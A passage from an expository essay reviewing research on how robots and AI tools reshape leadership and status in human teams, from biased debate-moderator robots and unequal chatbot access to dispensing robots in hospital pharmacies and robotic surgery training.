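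The dog chose whom to favour at random, so its choice was no evidence of who searches well or who listens. A poor leader could do little damage in a simple search with a reliable dog, but in a rescue, the same kind of choice could put the less able person in charge and make the more able one feel less responsible for the outcome. Carsenti and colleagues cite an algorithm by Kwon and colleagues that identifies leaders and followers in a team, and they mention the idea that robots could estimate which leader would suit a team best. A robot that did this well before favouring someone would solve much of this problem, but nobody has combined the two.

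This also raises a question of legitimacy, since emergent leadership is attractive partly because the team chooses its leader. In the sports example, whoever programs the robot chooses the captain, and the players accept the choice more readily because they don't realise anyone has made it. If the captain later performs badly, the players may have trouble working out why they deferred.

Carsenti and colleagues recommend a robot that favours one person when a team needs a leader, and a robot that treats everyone alike when it needs balance. From their evidence, the even-handed dog looks like the safer default. Pairs who worked with it made almost no complaints about teamwork, and there is no sign that they searched any worse.

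### The debate moderator

The robot dog study paired people of the same gender so that gender wouldn't affect who led. In a mixed pair, one person may already have higher status before a robot joins them. Hitron, Megidish and colleagues (2022), in *AI bias in Human-Robot Interaction*, had a robot moderate debates between a man and a woman. It turned towards whoever's turn it was to speak, always gave the man more time and always picked him as the winner. The researchers told participants that the robot's algorithm drew on examples from humans. Even so, the vast majority saw no bias and explained the outcome by their own performance, often drawing on stereotypes. According to NoCamels, some said that the men had won because they stood straighter, were stronger or took up more space.

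Because the robot always favoured the man, the earlier experiment couldn't show whether people would have accepted a verdict for the woman as easily. Hitron, Morag and Erel (2023), in *Implications of AI Bias in HRI*, therefore ran three versions, in which the robot favoured the man, the woman or neither, with 11 pairs of students in each. The robot was a simple, rather lamp-like object that communicated only by moving. A researcher introduced it as a debate judge that had learned from a vast number of real debates, but its movements followed a fixed script.

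Each pair debated the regulation of television content, with the sides balanced between men and women, and each person could speak only while the robot faced them. Both got 30 seconds in the first of four rounds. In the biased versions, the favoured person kept getting 30 seconds while the other got 15, then 10, then 10, for totals of 120 and 65 seconds. The robot then declared the favoured person the winner by turning to them. In the neutral version, both got 30 seconds in every round and the debate ended in a tie.

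Immediately afterwards, the participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link ideas. They used two keys to sort names as male or female and words as relating to leadership ("ambitious") or support ("helpful"). Male names shared a key with leadership words in one block, which fits the stereotype, and female names did in another. People who associate leadership with men tend to be slower in the second arrangement, because the shared key pairs ideas they don't normally link.

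| Robot favoured | Average response, leadership paired with women (ms) | Average response, leadership paired with men (ms) | Difference (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | 1,147 | 976 | 171 |
| Neither | 1,100 | 1,026 | 73 |
| The woman | 926 | 957 | −31 |

The stereotype was stronger after debates that favoured the man than after neutral ones (p = 0.04) and weaker after debates that favoured the woman (p = 0.05), with a shift of roughly 100 milliseconds in each direction. Hitron and colleagues write that the robot that favoured women eliminated stereotypical thinking in their sample. "Eliminated" is a strong word for finding no gap among 22 people a few minutes after a debate. There was no test beforehand, so the groups may have differed from the start, and a faster key press doesn't show that someone will treat a colleague differently.

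Participants' views of who should have won are closer to a measure of status. After neutral debates, which the robot declared a tie, 7 of the 11 men thought the man should have won, while only 1 of the 11 women thought the woman should have. When the robot chose the man, 17 of 22 participants agreed, including 7 of the 11 women who had just lost. When it chose the woman, 14 of 22 agreed, including 5 of the 11 men. The difference between 17 and 14 could easily be due to chance. So the robot's verdict was persuasive even when it went against the stereotype, at least among students who believed the robot was an expert judge.

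Some of this agreement with the robot's verdict may have been reasonable. The favoured debater had nearly twice as long to speak, which left more time to make points and answer objections, and so may have argued better. If so, the extra time the robot gave helped produce the performance that seemed to justify its verdict, much as extra turns at Tetris helped the favoured players score.

### Whether people notice

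Only 4 of the 66 participants attributed the robot's behaviour to bias. All four had been in debates that the woman won, and three were men. One said that the robot was "drawn to her feminine voice". The pattern suggests that people suspect bias when a verdict upsets the usual ranking and otherwise assume the verdict reflects merit, but with four people it could easily be chance.

Participants were less gullible than the low number suggests. Each saw only one debate, and nobody can infer a gender bias from one verdict, since a fair judge would also pick the man in many debates. Overlooking the unequal speaking time is harder to excuse, because anyone could have noticed it without knowing how the robot treated other pairs. Yet 14 of 22 participants in the version that favoured men, and 15 of 22 in the version that favoured women, called the robot objective. One woman whom the robot had favoured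 said that it had split the time evenly. Like the Tetris players with 90% of the turns, she underestimated her own advantage.

People do notice favouritism in other circumstances. In *The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot* (2026), Claure, Narcomey and colleagues had 36 pairs play Space Invaders side by side, with a $2 bonus for each player who reached a target score. A robot controlled a third spaceship that helped them shoot. In the biased versions, it helped one player for 50 seconds of every minute. The robot explained its policy before the game and announced each switch aloud. When asked, 85.8% of participants correctly identified the policy. They rated biased policies 2.87 out of 5 for fairness and unbiased ones 3.71, and the gap was widest at the end, once they knew who had earned the bonus.

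People also kept rating a robot as less fair after it stopped favouring one side. In a companion experiment, 40 people played against one robot while a second robot helped both sides. When the helper was biased for the first minute, its fairness rating fell from 2.88 to 1.92, and after a second minute of equal help it rose only to 2.22. People the helper favoured did not rate it significantly fairer than people it neglected. Their opponent was a machine, though, and they might have felt differently about having an advantage over a person.

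The two robots differed in their roles as well as their announcements. The Space Invaders robot had no good reason to prefer one player, but the debate robot's job was to judge people's merits, so participants could assume its unequal treatment was deserved. No experiment has tested the effects of announcements and roles separately, for instance by having a debate moderator announce how long each person had spoken. If people miss favouritism because they assume it is deserved, it will be hardest to spot in machines they trust to evaluate them.

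The dog's preference was easy to see, and one participant said, "It chose me." But in interviews, only 14 of the 40 people in pairs with a favourite talked about the dog's influence on the team, and only 4 of those 14 were unfavoured partners. People can therefore see that a robot prefers someone and still think the resulting leader emerged through personality or skill. Erel argues in the NoCamels article that users can't be expected to spot and resist a bias, and that the people who design the robot and its algorithm are responsible.

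### Making a ranking and reinforcing one

Expectation states theory gives a way to compare the two cases. Suppose that a robot's favour counts for as much as one general trait, such as education, though nobody has tested this. Between two strangers of the same gender and background, the favoured one would have an expectation advantage of about 0.37. If the group already expects more from men, a man favoured over a woman would have an advantage of about 0.66, because both traits count for him. If the robot favours the woman instead, the two traits would cancel out and neither would have an advantage.

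By this reasoning, a robot that favours a man in a mixed pair produces a more unequal team than the dog did, even though it adds less to the ranking than it would between equals. The larger practical difference probably comes afterwards. A verdict that fits a belief about men and women can strengthen that belief, which people then take into their next team, whereas a ranking that began with a nod has little to support it once the partners separate. The association test gives a hint of this, because the debate affected a later task unrelated to debating. Neither laboratory task lasted long enough to show whether either kind of ranking persists.

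The same reasoning makes a robot that favours women look attractive. Hitron and colleagues compare it to affirmative action, but they point out that employers and universities usually declare such policies openly, while people would probably take the robot's preference for an objective judgement. Whoever controlled the robot could also use it to push people's beliefs in the opposite direction.

Nobody appears to have repeated either the dog experiment or the debates exactly. In the closest later test, Ting-Han Lin and colleagues, including Erel, had 150 people answer personal questions in pairs while a lamp-like robot nodded or shook its head at each person's answer. As PsyPost reported in 2025, partners felt less close when the robot agreed with one and disagreed with the other, but their joint answers drew on both partners' ideas fairly evenly. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier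 results. The questions, such as what makes for a life well lived, had no right answers, so they fall outside the scope of expectation states theory. Participants also said they didn't take this robot's opinions very seriously.

*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) paired a newer model of the robot dog with one person at a time. The dog either followed the person closely and did a "happy dance" when they found a useful cube, or searched on its own. People trusted the attentive dog even when it was wrong. Because each person worked without human teammates, the experiment couldn't test whether the robot changed anyone's rank, but it suggests that the person a robot favours may also become the team member least inclined to question it.

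Robots may also favour some people without anyone intending it. *The Individual-Targeting Assumption* (Tanjim, Mayen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 63 studies of robots that take the initiative with groups of people. In 38 of them (60%), the robot treated people as separate targets and ignored the relationships between them. The same was true in 22 of the 24 studies where a robot joined an existing group. The most common problem, found in 18 papers, was that people the robot didn't address felt excluded or took less part. That count depends on judgement, since most of the researchers weren't looking for the problem. A robot that always approaches whoever looks at it first would, in effect, repeat the dog experiment with every group it met, except that confident people would probably get its attention more often than they would by chance.

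Teammates don't always go along with a robot's preference. In an experiment by Mongile and colleagues, described in the review, a robot left one member out, and the others responded by choosing that person more often.

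## When only one team member can use the machine

The robot dog singled a person out by walking up to them. An employer can similarly single someone out by making them the only team member with access to a machine. Factories, rescue services and surgical teams often train one person to operate a robot, and companies give AI tools to some staff before others.

Being the only member who can use the machine might give someone expert power, because colleagues value its information and can get it only through them. Colleagues would then ask them for advice and adopt more of their ideas. Sole access might instead make them an operator who misses the conversation while putting questions to the machine, and so feels left out and has less say. Or the rest of the team might leave the thinking to the machine. The team would then accept whatever it produced, members' views would converge, and the person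 reading out the answers could win arguments without knowing much.

### The robot liaison

Sebo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Strategies for the Inclusion of Human Members within Human-Robot Teams*, gave one person sole access to a robot in 26 groups of three teenagers at a Yale University programme. The groups had to decide which household objects would be most useful for surviving in a hostile environment. In the first round, two members got to know each other and then ranked 25 objects together, while the third ranked them alone in another room, which made the third an outsider. Each room had a Jibo, a small talking robot that answered questions about the objects.

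In the second round, all three participants sat with one Jibo and had 30 minutes to agree on the eight best objects. The experimenter told them that only one of them, the "robot liaison", could now ask Jibo about the objects and the surroundings. The liaison was one of the two insiders in 13 groups and the outsider in the other 13.

Afterwards, participants rated how far they agreed with statements such as "this group gives me the feeling that I belong". Liaisons averaged 4.08 out of 5 and the other members 4.35 (p = 0.021). Both averages are high, so the liaisons felt a little less included than the others but not excluded. Sebo and colleagues describe the scale as running from 1 for strong agreement to 5 for strong disagreement, which is probably a mistake. It would reverse the finding, but it would also mean that nearly everyone denied belonging.

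The groups' decisions depended on who held the role. This table shows what share of the objects in each category reached the final list:

| Who had ranked the object in their top eight | Insider as liaison | Outsider as liaison |
|---|---|---|
| Both the insiders and the outsider | 71% | 79% |
| Only the insiders | 42% | 40% |
| Only the outsider | 47% | 32% |
| Neither | 14% | 15% |

When the outsider was the liaison, the group's list of eight objects included about one fewer that only the outsider had favoured (p = 0.027). The insiders' favourites didn't take its place, since they were adopted equally often in both arrangements. The result would not be significant after correcting for testing all four categories, so it is weaker than the finding on inclusion.

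Sebo and colleagues suggest that exclusive access to the robot gave the liaison more influence, and that this was isolating, as leadership was in earlier research. A few participants saw the role as powerful, and one wrote that being the only person allowed to question Jibo "made me more dominant". But most saw no effect of status on the group, and there is no sign in the table that the liaison's ideas had more influence.

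Their other explanation fits better. The role marked the liaison as different, which created a faultline, a division in a group along some noticeable characteristic. Making the outsider the liaison put this division where the group was already split, while choosing an insider put it between two people who had just worked together, which may have made the outsider seem less separate. Every group in the experiment had a liaison, so the results can't show whether having the role hurt outsiders or whether giving it to an insider helped them.

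The role was also a weak source of expert power. The liaison controlled the questions, but Jibo answered aloud for everyone to hear and volunteered some hints. It is unclear whether liaisons missed out on the team's conversation. Sebo and colleagues recorded how long each person talked but don't report whether liaisons talked less. They report only the effect of Jibo's encouraging remarks, which led outsiders to talk more and, by one of two comparisons, liaisons too.

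### One chatbot between two people

When only one teammate can use an AI system, that person has more control, because a partner learns only what the user passes on. *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity* (*Frontiers in Psychology*, 2025) reports an experiment that tested this arrangement with 120 students at a Chinese university, who worked face to face in pairs.

Each pair wrote two short press releases in Chinese, first for an electric bicycle and then for augmented-reality glasses. Nobody could use AI for the bicycle release. For the glasses release, in 40 pairs one randomly chosen partner could use Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, and in the other 20 pairs both partners could. Marketing professionals graded the texts without knowing which pairs had used AI.

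| Measure | No access (first task, 60 pairs) | One partner with access (40 pairs) | Both partners with access (20 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the text (1–7) | 4.98 | 5.65 | 5.25 |
| Minutes taken | 30.5 | 10.0 | 15.2 |
| Difference between what the partners said | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Pairs with one AI user wrote texts about 0.8 standard deviations better than pairs with two, and finished five minutes sooner. This comparison is more reliable than the one with no access because pairs were randomly assigned one user or two. Every pair worked without AI first, so practice and the change of product may account for some of the improvement over working without it.

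Partial access also made the partners' contributions more lopsided. In the first task, the partner who asked more questions asked about 1.3 for every one the other asked. When only one partner had Kimi, the ratio rose to roughly three to one. Answers also became more lopsided, though the evidence for that is weaker. Disagreement and tension made up a share of the conversation about 2.8 percentage points higher than in pairs with two users, a large difference given that such remarks had made up less than 3% of the conversation in the first task.

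The researchers draw on expectation states theory to argue that access to AI can raise a person's status, much as a degree can. But no participant rated a partner's competence or rank, so the experiment didn't measure perceived status. The closest evidence is the lopsided questioning, which the researchers interpret as the partner without AI seeking guidance from the partner with it, and that would fit expert power.

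But the ratio divides the larger number of questions by the smaller, regardless of who asked them. The person typing may have kept asking the other what to tell Kimi, in which case the ratio would describe an operator taking instructions. The researchers had transcripts of every conversation, so counting users' and non-users' questions separately could settle which it was.

The last row of the table bears on whether sole access frees the other person from thinking. The researchers used software to turn everything each partner said into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scaled each vector to length 1. The difference between the partners is then

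d = 1 − u · v

where u and v are the two vectors and u · v is their dot product, which is 1 when they point the same way. A higher d means that the partners talked about more different things. With one user, d was about the same as without AI. With two, it fell significantly, so partners converged when both had the chatbot and not when one did.

This counts against the idea that a partner without AI stops thinking, but the measure doesn't distinguish independent ideas from a division of labour. If one person reads out drafts and the other comments on them, their words will differ even if the second person contributes little. The pairs also did in ten minutes what had taken them half an hour before, so Kimi probably wrote much of the text.

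An earlier experiment found no advantage in limiting access. Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams*, gave 122 teams of three to five people either no AI, one shared connection to ChatGPT or one connection per member. The quality of their work averaged 5.59 out of 10 without AI, 5.99 with a shared connection and 5.97 with a connection each. The whole team could use the shared connection, so nobody had sole access, as the Kimi user did. Among teams with a connection for everyone, those in which one or a few members did most of the work with ChatGPT performed better. However, those teams chose to work that way, and well-organised teams may be more likely to divide up the job.

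### Needing the person or needing the machine

The person who relays a machine's answers is harder to replace when colleagues need help interpreting them. Jibo's answers about soda cans and blizzards needed no interpretation. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg and colleagues, 2022) reports a 31-month study of the Dutch police as they introduced an algorithm that predicted where crime would occur. Intelligence officers explained its output to police managers. At first they just passed the predictions on. Later they interpreted them, and eventually they chose what the managers received, which gave them considerable influence. The managers couldn't easily do without the officers because the predictions were opaque.

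The study suggests that expert power comes less from having access to the system than from being the only one who seems to understand its output. This also gives the officers a reason to keep colleagues dependent, since anyone who learned to read the predictions would need the officers less. The study covered one organisation and had no comparison group, but it followed people for far longer than any of the laboratory experiments.

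Evidence that operators lose touch with the group comes mostly from classrooms. In *Exploring the Usage of Generative AI for Group Project-Based Offline Art Courses* (2025), some groups of primary school children made one member their AI specialist, who collected the others' questions and reported back. This gave the discussion some structure, but it didn't necessarily draw in children who were already less involved. Groups with AI rated their engagement no higher than groups without it. The specialists must have followed at least some of the conversation, since they had to consult everyone.

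An AI assistant can still compete with a partner for attention. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), pairs of people wrote code together with either one shared assistant or a personal one each. They found the shared assistant significantly less disruptive. Personal assistants interrupted the partners' dialogue, and participants sometimes muted them. Both partners had an assistant, so the study did not test what happens when only one does. In that case, the interruption might be worse for the other partner, who could only wait.

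In *Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?* (2025), a student preparing for a classroom debate said that AI answers saved effort by settling disagreements within the group, because "we subconsciously believe" that they make sense. When a team works like this, whoever words the question has some control over who wins the argument. Other students criticised the AI's opinions before using them, and said that this strengthened their own views. The person at the keyboard has much less power in a team that does this.

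### Access in real workplaces

Companies introducing AI often give access to only some workers, but few studies have looked at how this affects teams. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a field experiment with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, compared workers with more and fewer close colleagues who had Copilot. The researchers expected larger changes in meetings and in who did the main editing of documents where more colleagues had it, but found no significant differences. The test was weak because even in the group with more access, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average, and many workers had just one close colleague with it.

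The best evidence on standing among colleagues comes from *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment with 316 employees from 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some got an AI assistant that drew on the firm's own knowledge, and the rest worked as usual. After three months, employees with the assistant had become significantly more central in the firm's networks, meaning they worked and shared knowledge with more colleagues.

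Employees with the assistant gained about 7.8 collaboration ties on average, compared with 1.1 for the others, according to HCL Review's summary of the experiment, *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*. They also gained 5.2 knowledge-sharing ties, compared with 0.8. Some of the new ties were incoming, so colleagues were seeking them out more often. This is what the theory of expert power predicts, and it happened among people doing their ordinary jobs.

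Technical specialists gained more knowledge-sharing ties than sales staff did, while sales staff had a larger increase in the number of projects they handled. An assistant with such uneven effects could mean that the people who look productive are not the ones colleagues consult. A manager who judged staff by completed projects would miss the specialists' new ties.

However, the experiment may not show what happens when teammates have unequal access. In one version of the abstract, the researchers assigned whole teams to use the assistant or not, while in the revised version, *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, they assigned "members of 42 teams". If they assigned whole teams, everyone in a team had the same access and the gain was in standing across the firm. Outgoing ties grew as well as incoming ones, so part of the effect may be that people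 with more free time contacted more colleagues, who then contacted them back. The abstracts also don't cover whether people who were consulted more often changed what their colleagues decided.

Colleagues may also rely on a teammate more while respecting them less. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, found that people judged employees who got help from AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than employees who got other help or none. The 1,215 participants rated brief descriptions of hypothetical employees, according to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In a separate hiring task with real incentives, participants who didn't use AI were less likely to hire AI users.

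Access to AI probably doesn't raise a person's status the way a degree or a senior rank does, because many people seem to take AI use as a sign of incompetence. The only AI user in a team could therefore gain power, because the others need the output, but lose status, because they think the user isn't really doing the work. The loss of status probably depends a lot on whether the user chose the tool or the employer assigned it, since colleagues have less reason to suspect laziness if it was assigned.

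Access can also change the standing of those who don't have it, by making the user need them less. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) had 248 knowledge workers rate imagined scenarios in which they did a task with or without AI. The workers said they would be less inclined to ask colleagues for help after working with AI, especially on brainstorming. The study measured only intentions, and employees in the European firm, who actually had an assistant, formed more ties with colleagues. Both results may hold if people stop asking colleagues routine questions but spend the time saved on joint work.

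Losing those questions could matter to a specialist. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI matched the performance of teams without it, and people using AI produced balanced product ideas whatever their specialism. A marketing expert's knowledge is less scarce when a colleague in research can get a reasonable marketing plan from a chatbot. Chow and colleagues found that workers were more willing to ask colleagues for help when they used AI in a shared workspace that colleagues could see. They also found that AI use put ordinary staff's relationships with colleagues at greater risk than those of managers, whose authority gives people other reasons to come to them.

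## Robots in hospital pharmacies and operating rooms

Most of the experiments described so far lasted less than an hour, too short to show whether a change in standing survives once people are used to the machine. In hospitals, researchers have followed staff for months or years. Most of these studies are ethnographies, in which researchers watch people at work, interview them and trace how one event led to another. Ethnographies rarely have a control group, so they are better for explaining how a change happened than for measuring its size. Hospitals also have a formal hierarchy, based on years of training and on licences that limit who may do what.

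### Dispensing robots in two pharmacies

In *Reconfiguring Boundary Relations* (2012), Barrett, Oborn and colleagues studied two UK hospital pharmacies about 20 miles apart, which they call Duke and Princess. Each had about 12 full-time staff and dispensed 300 to 350 prescriptions a day. Duke installed a dispensing robot in spring 2004 and Princess in October 2005. The researchers observed for 20 days, sat in on five project meetings and held 41 formal interviews, interviewing some people several times.

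Each pharmacy employed pharmacists, technicians and assistants. Pharmacists had at least four years of university education and a further year of practical training, and only they could screen prescriptions. Technicians had at least two years of college training and did most of the labelling and picking of medicines. Assistants, who needed no training, stocked the shelves and took supplies to the wards. Before the robots came, everyone collected boxes from the same shelves, a chore that staff called "shopping".

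Each robot stored around 10,000 items in closet-like cabinets. When a technician ordered a medicine by computer, a mechanical arm found the box by its barcode and sent it down a chute to the front of the pharmacy. Assistants loaded the robot from the back.

Loading soon became a problem because the arm could move only one item at a time, and the software put patients' prescriptions first, ward orders second and loading last. Pharmacists and technicians had a say in this order, but assistants did not. Around noon, when the clinics sent many patients at once, the assistants had to wait while boxes piled up on trolleys. Some missed breaks or worked late. The software allocated the arm's time, much as the robot arm described earlier allocated wooden blocks, but here the favoured groups had helped to set the rule.

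The assistants' ward orders also delayed the front of the pharmacy. A technician complained that an assistant had ordered 40 packs of an eye ointment at once, which she thought would occupy the robot for five minutes. A pharmacist and the chief technician then capped orders at nine of any one item, which by her estimate would take about a minute. By the next day the cap was in effect, and the assistants had to pick larger orders by hand.

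Changes that helped the assistants took much longer. In January 2005, Duke got a longer feed belt, which let the assistants scan up to 60 items and leave the robot to store them. A chute and an ordering system for ward supplies followed in February 2006, nearly two years after the robot arrived. "We were happy to let it ride because it didn't affect me," a pharmacy manager said.

Technicians gained the most new skills. They took courses on maintaining the robot, were the first to deal with breakdowns and took over much of the routine reprogramming from the pharmacists. One pharmacist said that if the chief technician left, "we'd be stuck". Technicians gained status along with this expert power. They compared their robot with the equipment of other medical professions, and their new skills supported their campaign for formal registration as health professionals.

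Assistants had no password for the robot, so they couldn't clear even a simple jam. The researchers watched one assistant walk to the front of the pharmacy to fetch a technician, who nudged a box into place within seconds and left. It was the fifth time that day the assistant had needed help, and she said technicians didn't want to show people without a degree how to do it. An assistant also said the passwords made people feel "like a second-class citizen".

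The new belt also led to a new kind of mistake, in which the robot sometimes delivered the wrong medicine. The software appeared to be the cause, but pharmacists and technicians assumed that the robot couldn't be wrong, and they began to stand over the assistants and tell them how to load it. The errors were still happening when the fieldwork ended. Expectation states theory would predict this response, because a group that expects little of its lowest-ranked members will tend to look for mistakes in their work first. Here, staff also presumed that the robot was more competent than the assistants.

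Pharmacists got the time they had wanted for research and for patients on the wards. They came to depend on the technicians, but that didn't threaten them, because they had given up work they found mundane and still supervised the pharmacy. Dispensing errors fell overall and efficiency improved, so the project met its official goals. The managers later admitted that the assistants had suffered as a result. "We forgot about them," one said. This makes the assistants' complaints more credible, since the managers had reason to defend the project.

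### What the robot caused and what people decided

Each of the assistants' problems had a mechanical cause, and each also depended on a choice that somebody made:

| Problem for the assistants | Feature of the robot | Choice by staff or managers |
|---|---|---|
| Long waits to load stock | One arm, which moved one item at a time | Loading came last in the queue |
| Repeated calls for help | Boxes jammed the arm | Assistants had no password or repair training |
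| Large orders picked by hand | A large order occupied the arm for minutes | A cap of nine per item |
| Cramped, cluttered workspace | Large cabinets that took up floor space | The robot stood between the front and the back |
| Close supervision | Wrong medicines after the new belt arrived | Staff blamed the people loading it |

The two pharmacies bought robots from competing vendors, yet the effects on staff were very similar. The sites shared a chief pharmacist, covered each other's night shifts and exchanged software fixes, so they count as little more than one case and are weak evidence that any dispensing robot would raise technicians' standing and lower assistants'. Barrett and colleagues contrast them with the two radiology departments in Stephen Barley's 1986 study, which had just acquired CT scanners. Those hospitals had no formal relationship, and the same type of machine led to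 different outcomes at each.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that the result could have been quite different if the assistants had joined the planning meetings or received access and training. Neither pharmacy tried this, so the suggestion remains a judgement. It is most convincing for the passwords. Shorter waits would have required a faster machine or slower service for patients, but teaching assistants to move a stuck box would have taken almost no effort.

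### Trainee surgeons who lost their practice

In the most common form of robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console several feet from the patient and steers instruments on the arms of a robot, usually the da Vinci. Surgeons in the United States did more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, 73% more than in 2012, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020).

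*Shadow Learning* (Beane, 2019) compared how trainee surgeons learned robotic and traditional open surgery. Beane observed 94 operations totaling 478 hours over two years at five hospitals, according to his account quoted in SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). He then interviewed senior surgeons at 13 more teaching hospitals, along with trainees those surgeons considered either high-performing or average.

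In *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (2020), Beane describes a senior resident, Kristen, in open and robotic prostate surgery. In the open operation, she and the senior surgeon both have their hands in the patient, and she leads under his guidance. Six months later, in the robotic version, she mostly watches and will be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes in four hours. If she makes a mistake, the surgeon can take back control by tapping a screen, and everyone in the room will know.

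Open surgery usually takes four hands, so a surgeon has to let the trainee take part, however slow the trainee is. With the robot, one expert can do nearly everything. The trainee had some power because the surgeon valued the second pair of hands, and the robot removed that source of power. In a Robohub article, Beane wrote that trainees at his sites got ten to twenty times less operating time as a result.

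Intuitive, the manufacturer, introduced a second console that lets a senior surgeon hand control to a trainee, but Beane saw no notable increase in trainees' time at the controls. A shortage of equipment therefore can't fully explain why trainees get so little practice. Surgeons also keep the controls because they answer for the patient's safety, and trainees work more slowly and make more mistakes. The same reasons apply in open surgery, but there the surgeon needs help to operate.

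Only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot, and they did so through what Beane calls shadow learning, which departed from the norms of their training. They specialised in robotic surgery early, which left them with weaker general skills. They rehearsed on simulators and with videos of operations, and they found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision. These practices conflicted with hospital policies, but hospitals did not punish or forbid them.

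Urology had the most experience with the robot, and its residents found some of their chances to operate by rotating into departments where the senior surgeons were less skilled with it. These surgeons were less able to spot flaws in the residents' work and more willing to let them operate, and some even asked them for advice. A resident could thus hold expert power over someone with much more authority, but only because neither was fully expert.

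Rank among the trainees also changed. Beane (2018), in *Young surgeons are learning robotic surgery in the shadows*, reports that successful trainees gained console time at the expense of their struggling peers. This resembles the invented example of Ana and Ben, in which a small early lead brings more turns, which widen the lead. In this case, though, people allocated the turns. Because the robot made practice scarce, a surgeon's preference for one trainee mattered more than it would have in open surgery.

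Beane's comparison is stronger than a before-and-after study because he observed open and robotic surgery over the same period. The interviews are harder to interpret. Senior surgeons identified the high-performing trainees and also decide who gets to operate, so a trainee's reputation may partly reflect past opportunities. Console hours are also only a stand-in for skill. Still, the gap in practice is so large that it very likely has some effect.

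### The rest of the surgical team

Some nurses moved closer to the patient while trainees moved away. In *Losing Touch*, Sergeeva, Faraj and Huysman (2020) followed the use of a da Vinci robot for 25 months and found that the surgeon's move to the console led teams to redistribute tasks, which over time produced new specialisations and shifts in status. In *Transforming work practices of operating room teams*, Sergeeva, Huysman and Faraj (2015) had described expertise moving around the operating room of a major teaching hospital as people took up new positions.

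Faraj explains the sequence of changes in an article by Fadden, *What Robotic Surgery Reveals About Organizational Change*. Residents gather at the console because they can learn from the surgeon there. Nurses move into the space they leave at the table and take on surgical tasks that require more skill. Anaesthesiologists become responsible for the whole patient's safety as well as the anaesthetic, and have to plan for emergencies differently. A new specialist, the "robotic surgical nurse", emerges.

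But work at the table can also lose value. According to *Impacts of Telemanipulation in Robotic Assisted Surgery* (2019), surgical assistants stop holding and cutting tissue for the surgeon and instead untangle the robot's arms and change its tools. These findings may conflict less than they appear to, because a job's effect on someone's standing depends on what that person did before. A place beside the robot may be a promotion for a nurse who used to pass instruments, but a trainee surgeon who stands there removing smoke and fluid has lost the part of the job that leads to becoming a surgeon.

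The robot also gave some junior staff knowledge that surgeons lacked. From the console, a surgeon can't see most of the patient's body or the outside of the robot, and won't know that an arm has hit the patient's head unless someone says so. Scrub technicians, who pass instruments and work beside the patient, can see all of this. Beane found that some trainees took technical questions to the most experienced scrub technicians instead of the senior surgeon, often without the surgeon's knowledge. This gave the technicians influence over the trainees, but surgeons who never heard the questions had little reason to think more highly of the technicians.

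In *Sensing (Co)operations*, Cheatle, Pelikan and colleagues (2019) show that a surgeon can comply when the rest of the team challenges them openly. Over 14 months they observed 31 operations, 16 of them robotic, at two US teaching hospitals. The surgeon at the console had a magnified three-dimensional view from inside the patient, and the others followed the camera feed on large screens. Once, a nurse assisting at the patient's side couldn't see his own instrument until the surgeon moved the camera. He told the surgeon, "You gotta follow me," and the surgeon did.

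In another operation, staff watching the screens thought a robotic tool was dangerously close to the patient's bladder. The nurse assistant warned the surgeon and a scrub nurse called out, but the surgeon tersely dismissed them and continued. In an interview, he recalled an earlier clash with a team member who had questioned his judgement. He had relied on the hierarchy to settle it, but looking back, he thought the other man "might've been right".

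The surgeon therefore accepted direction on where to point the camera, which helped him do what he already intended, but did not accept warnings that he was about to injure someone, which challenged his judgement. Shared screens gave nurses evidence for speaking up but no authority. Taylor and colleagues designed their robot for nurses with such moments in mind.

Other teams have adapted differently. Cheatle and colleagues cite a series of studies by Rebecca Randell's group, which found that surgeons at the console depend more on what their team tells them and that this supports more collaborative decisions. Randell's group later examined how a team's experience and relationships affect who does what, in *How do team experience and relationships shape new divisions of labour* (2021). Both plausibly matter, since a surgeon who needs information from a nurse is more likely to act on it if the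 two have worked together before.

### How a machine changes an occupation's rank

In both pharmacies and operating rooms, the machine first changed what people could see and touch. In the pharmacies, most of the medicines were now inside a cabinet that assistants couldn't open, and in surgery the surgeon's hands were no longer on the patient. Then some tasks shrank or disappeared, such as collecting boxes from shelves or holding tissue, and new ones appeared, such as clearing jams and changing robotic instruments.

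Whoever then took charge of the robot gained power over colleagues who couldn't finish their own work without it. Training reinforced that power. Technicians went on courses because they repaired the robot, and the courses made them harder to replace. Assistants received no such training, which made it easier to believe that they couldn't do the repairs.

Workers who gained control tended to gain respect too, though not automatically. The pharmacy technicians did so partly because the robot impressed people and partly because the pharmacists supported their new role. Scrub technicians who quietly advised trainees had neither advantage. Barrett and colleagues report no change in anyone's pay, despite the new duties.

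In the pharmacies, these steps changed the gaps between occupations but not their order. Technicians came closer to pharmacists, assistants fell further behind technicians, and pharmacists stayed on top. Existing rank influenced each step, since pharmacists and technicians went to the planning meetings and so had a say in the robot's software. High-ranking groups can also defend themselves when a machine threatens their work. Barrett and colleagues cite Regula Burri (2008), who found that when new MRI technology challenged radiologists' authority to read images, radiologists renegotiated their responsibilities to protect their status.

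Staff can interrupt the sequence if they reorganise the work. The best example is an investment bank that Callen Anthony studied and Beane describes. The bank used algorithms to help value companies. Junior analysts pulled the raw reports and senior partners interpreted them without the juniors, so the juniors lost their chance to learn, much as the trainee surgeons had. But one group ignored this arrangement and did the analysis together. Its junior analysts learned to manage a whole valuation, and the group discovered that different software packages sometimes valued the same company billions of dollars apart.

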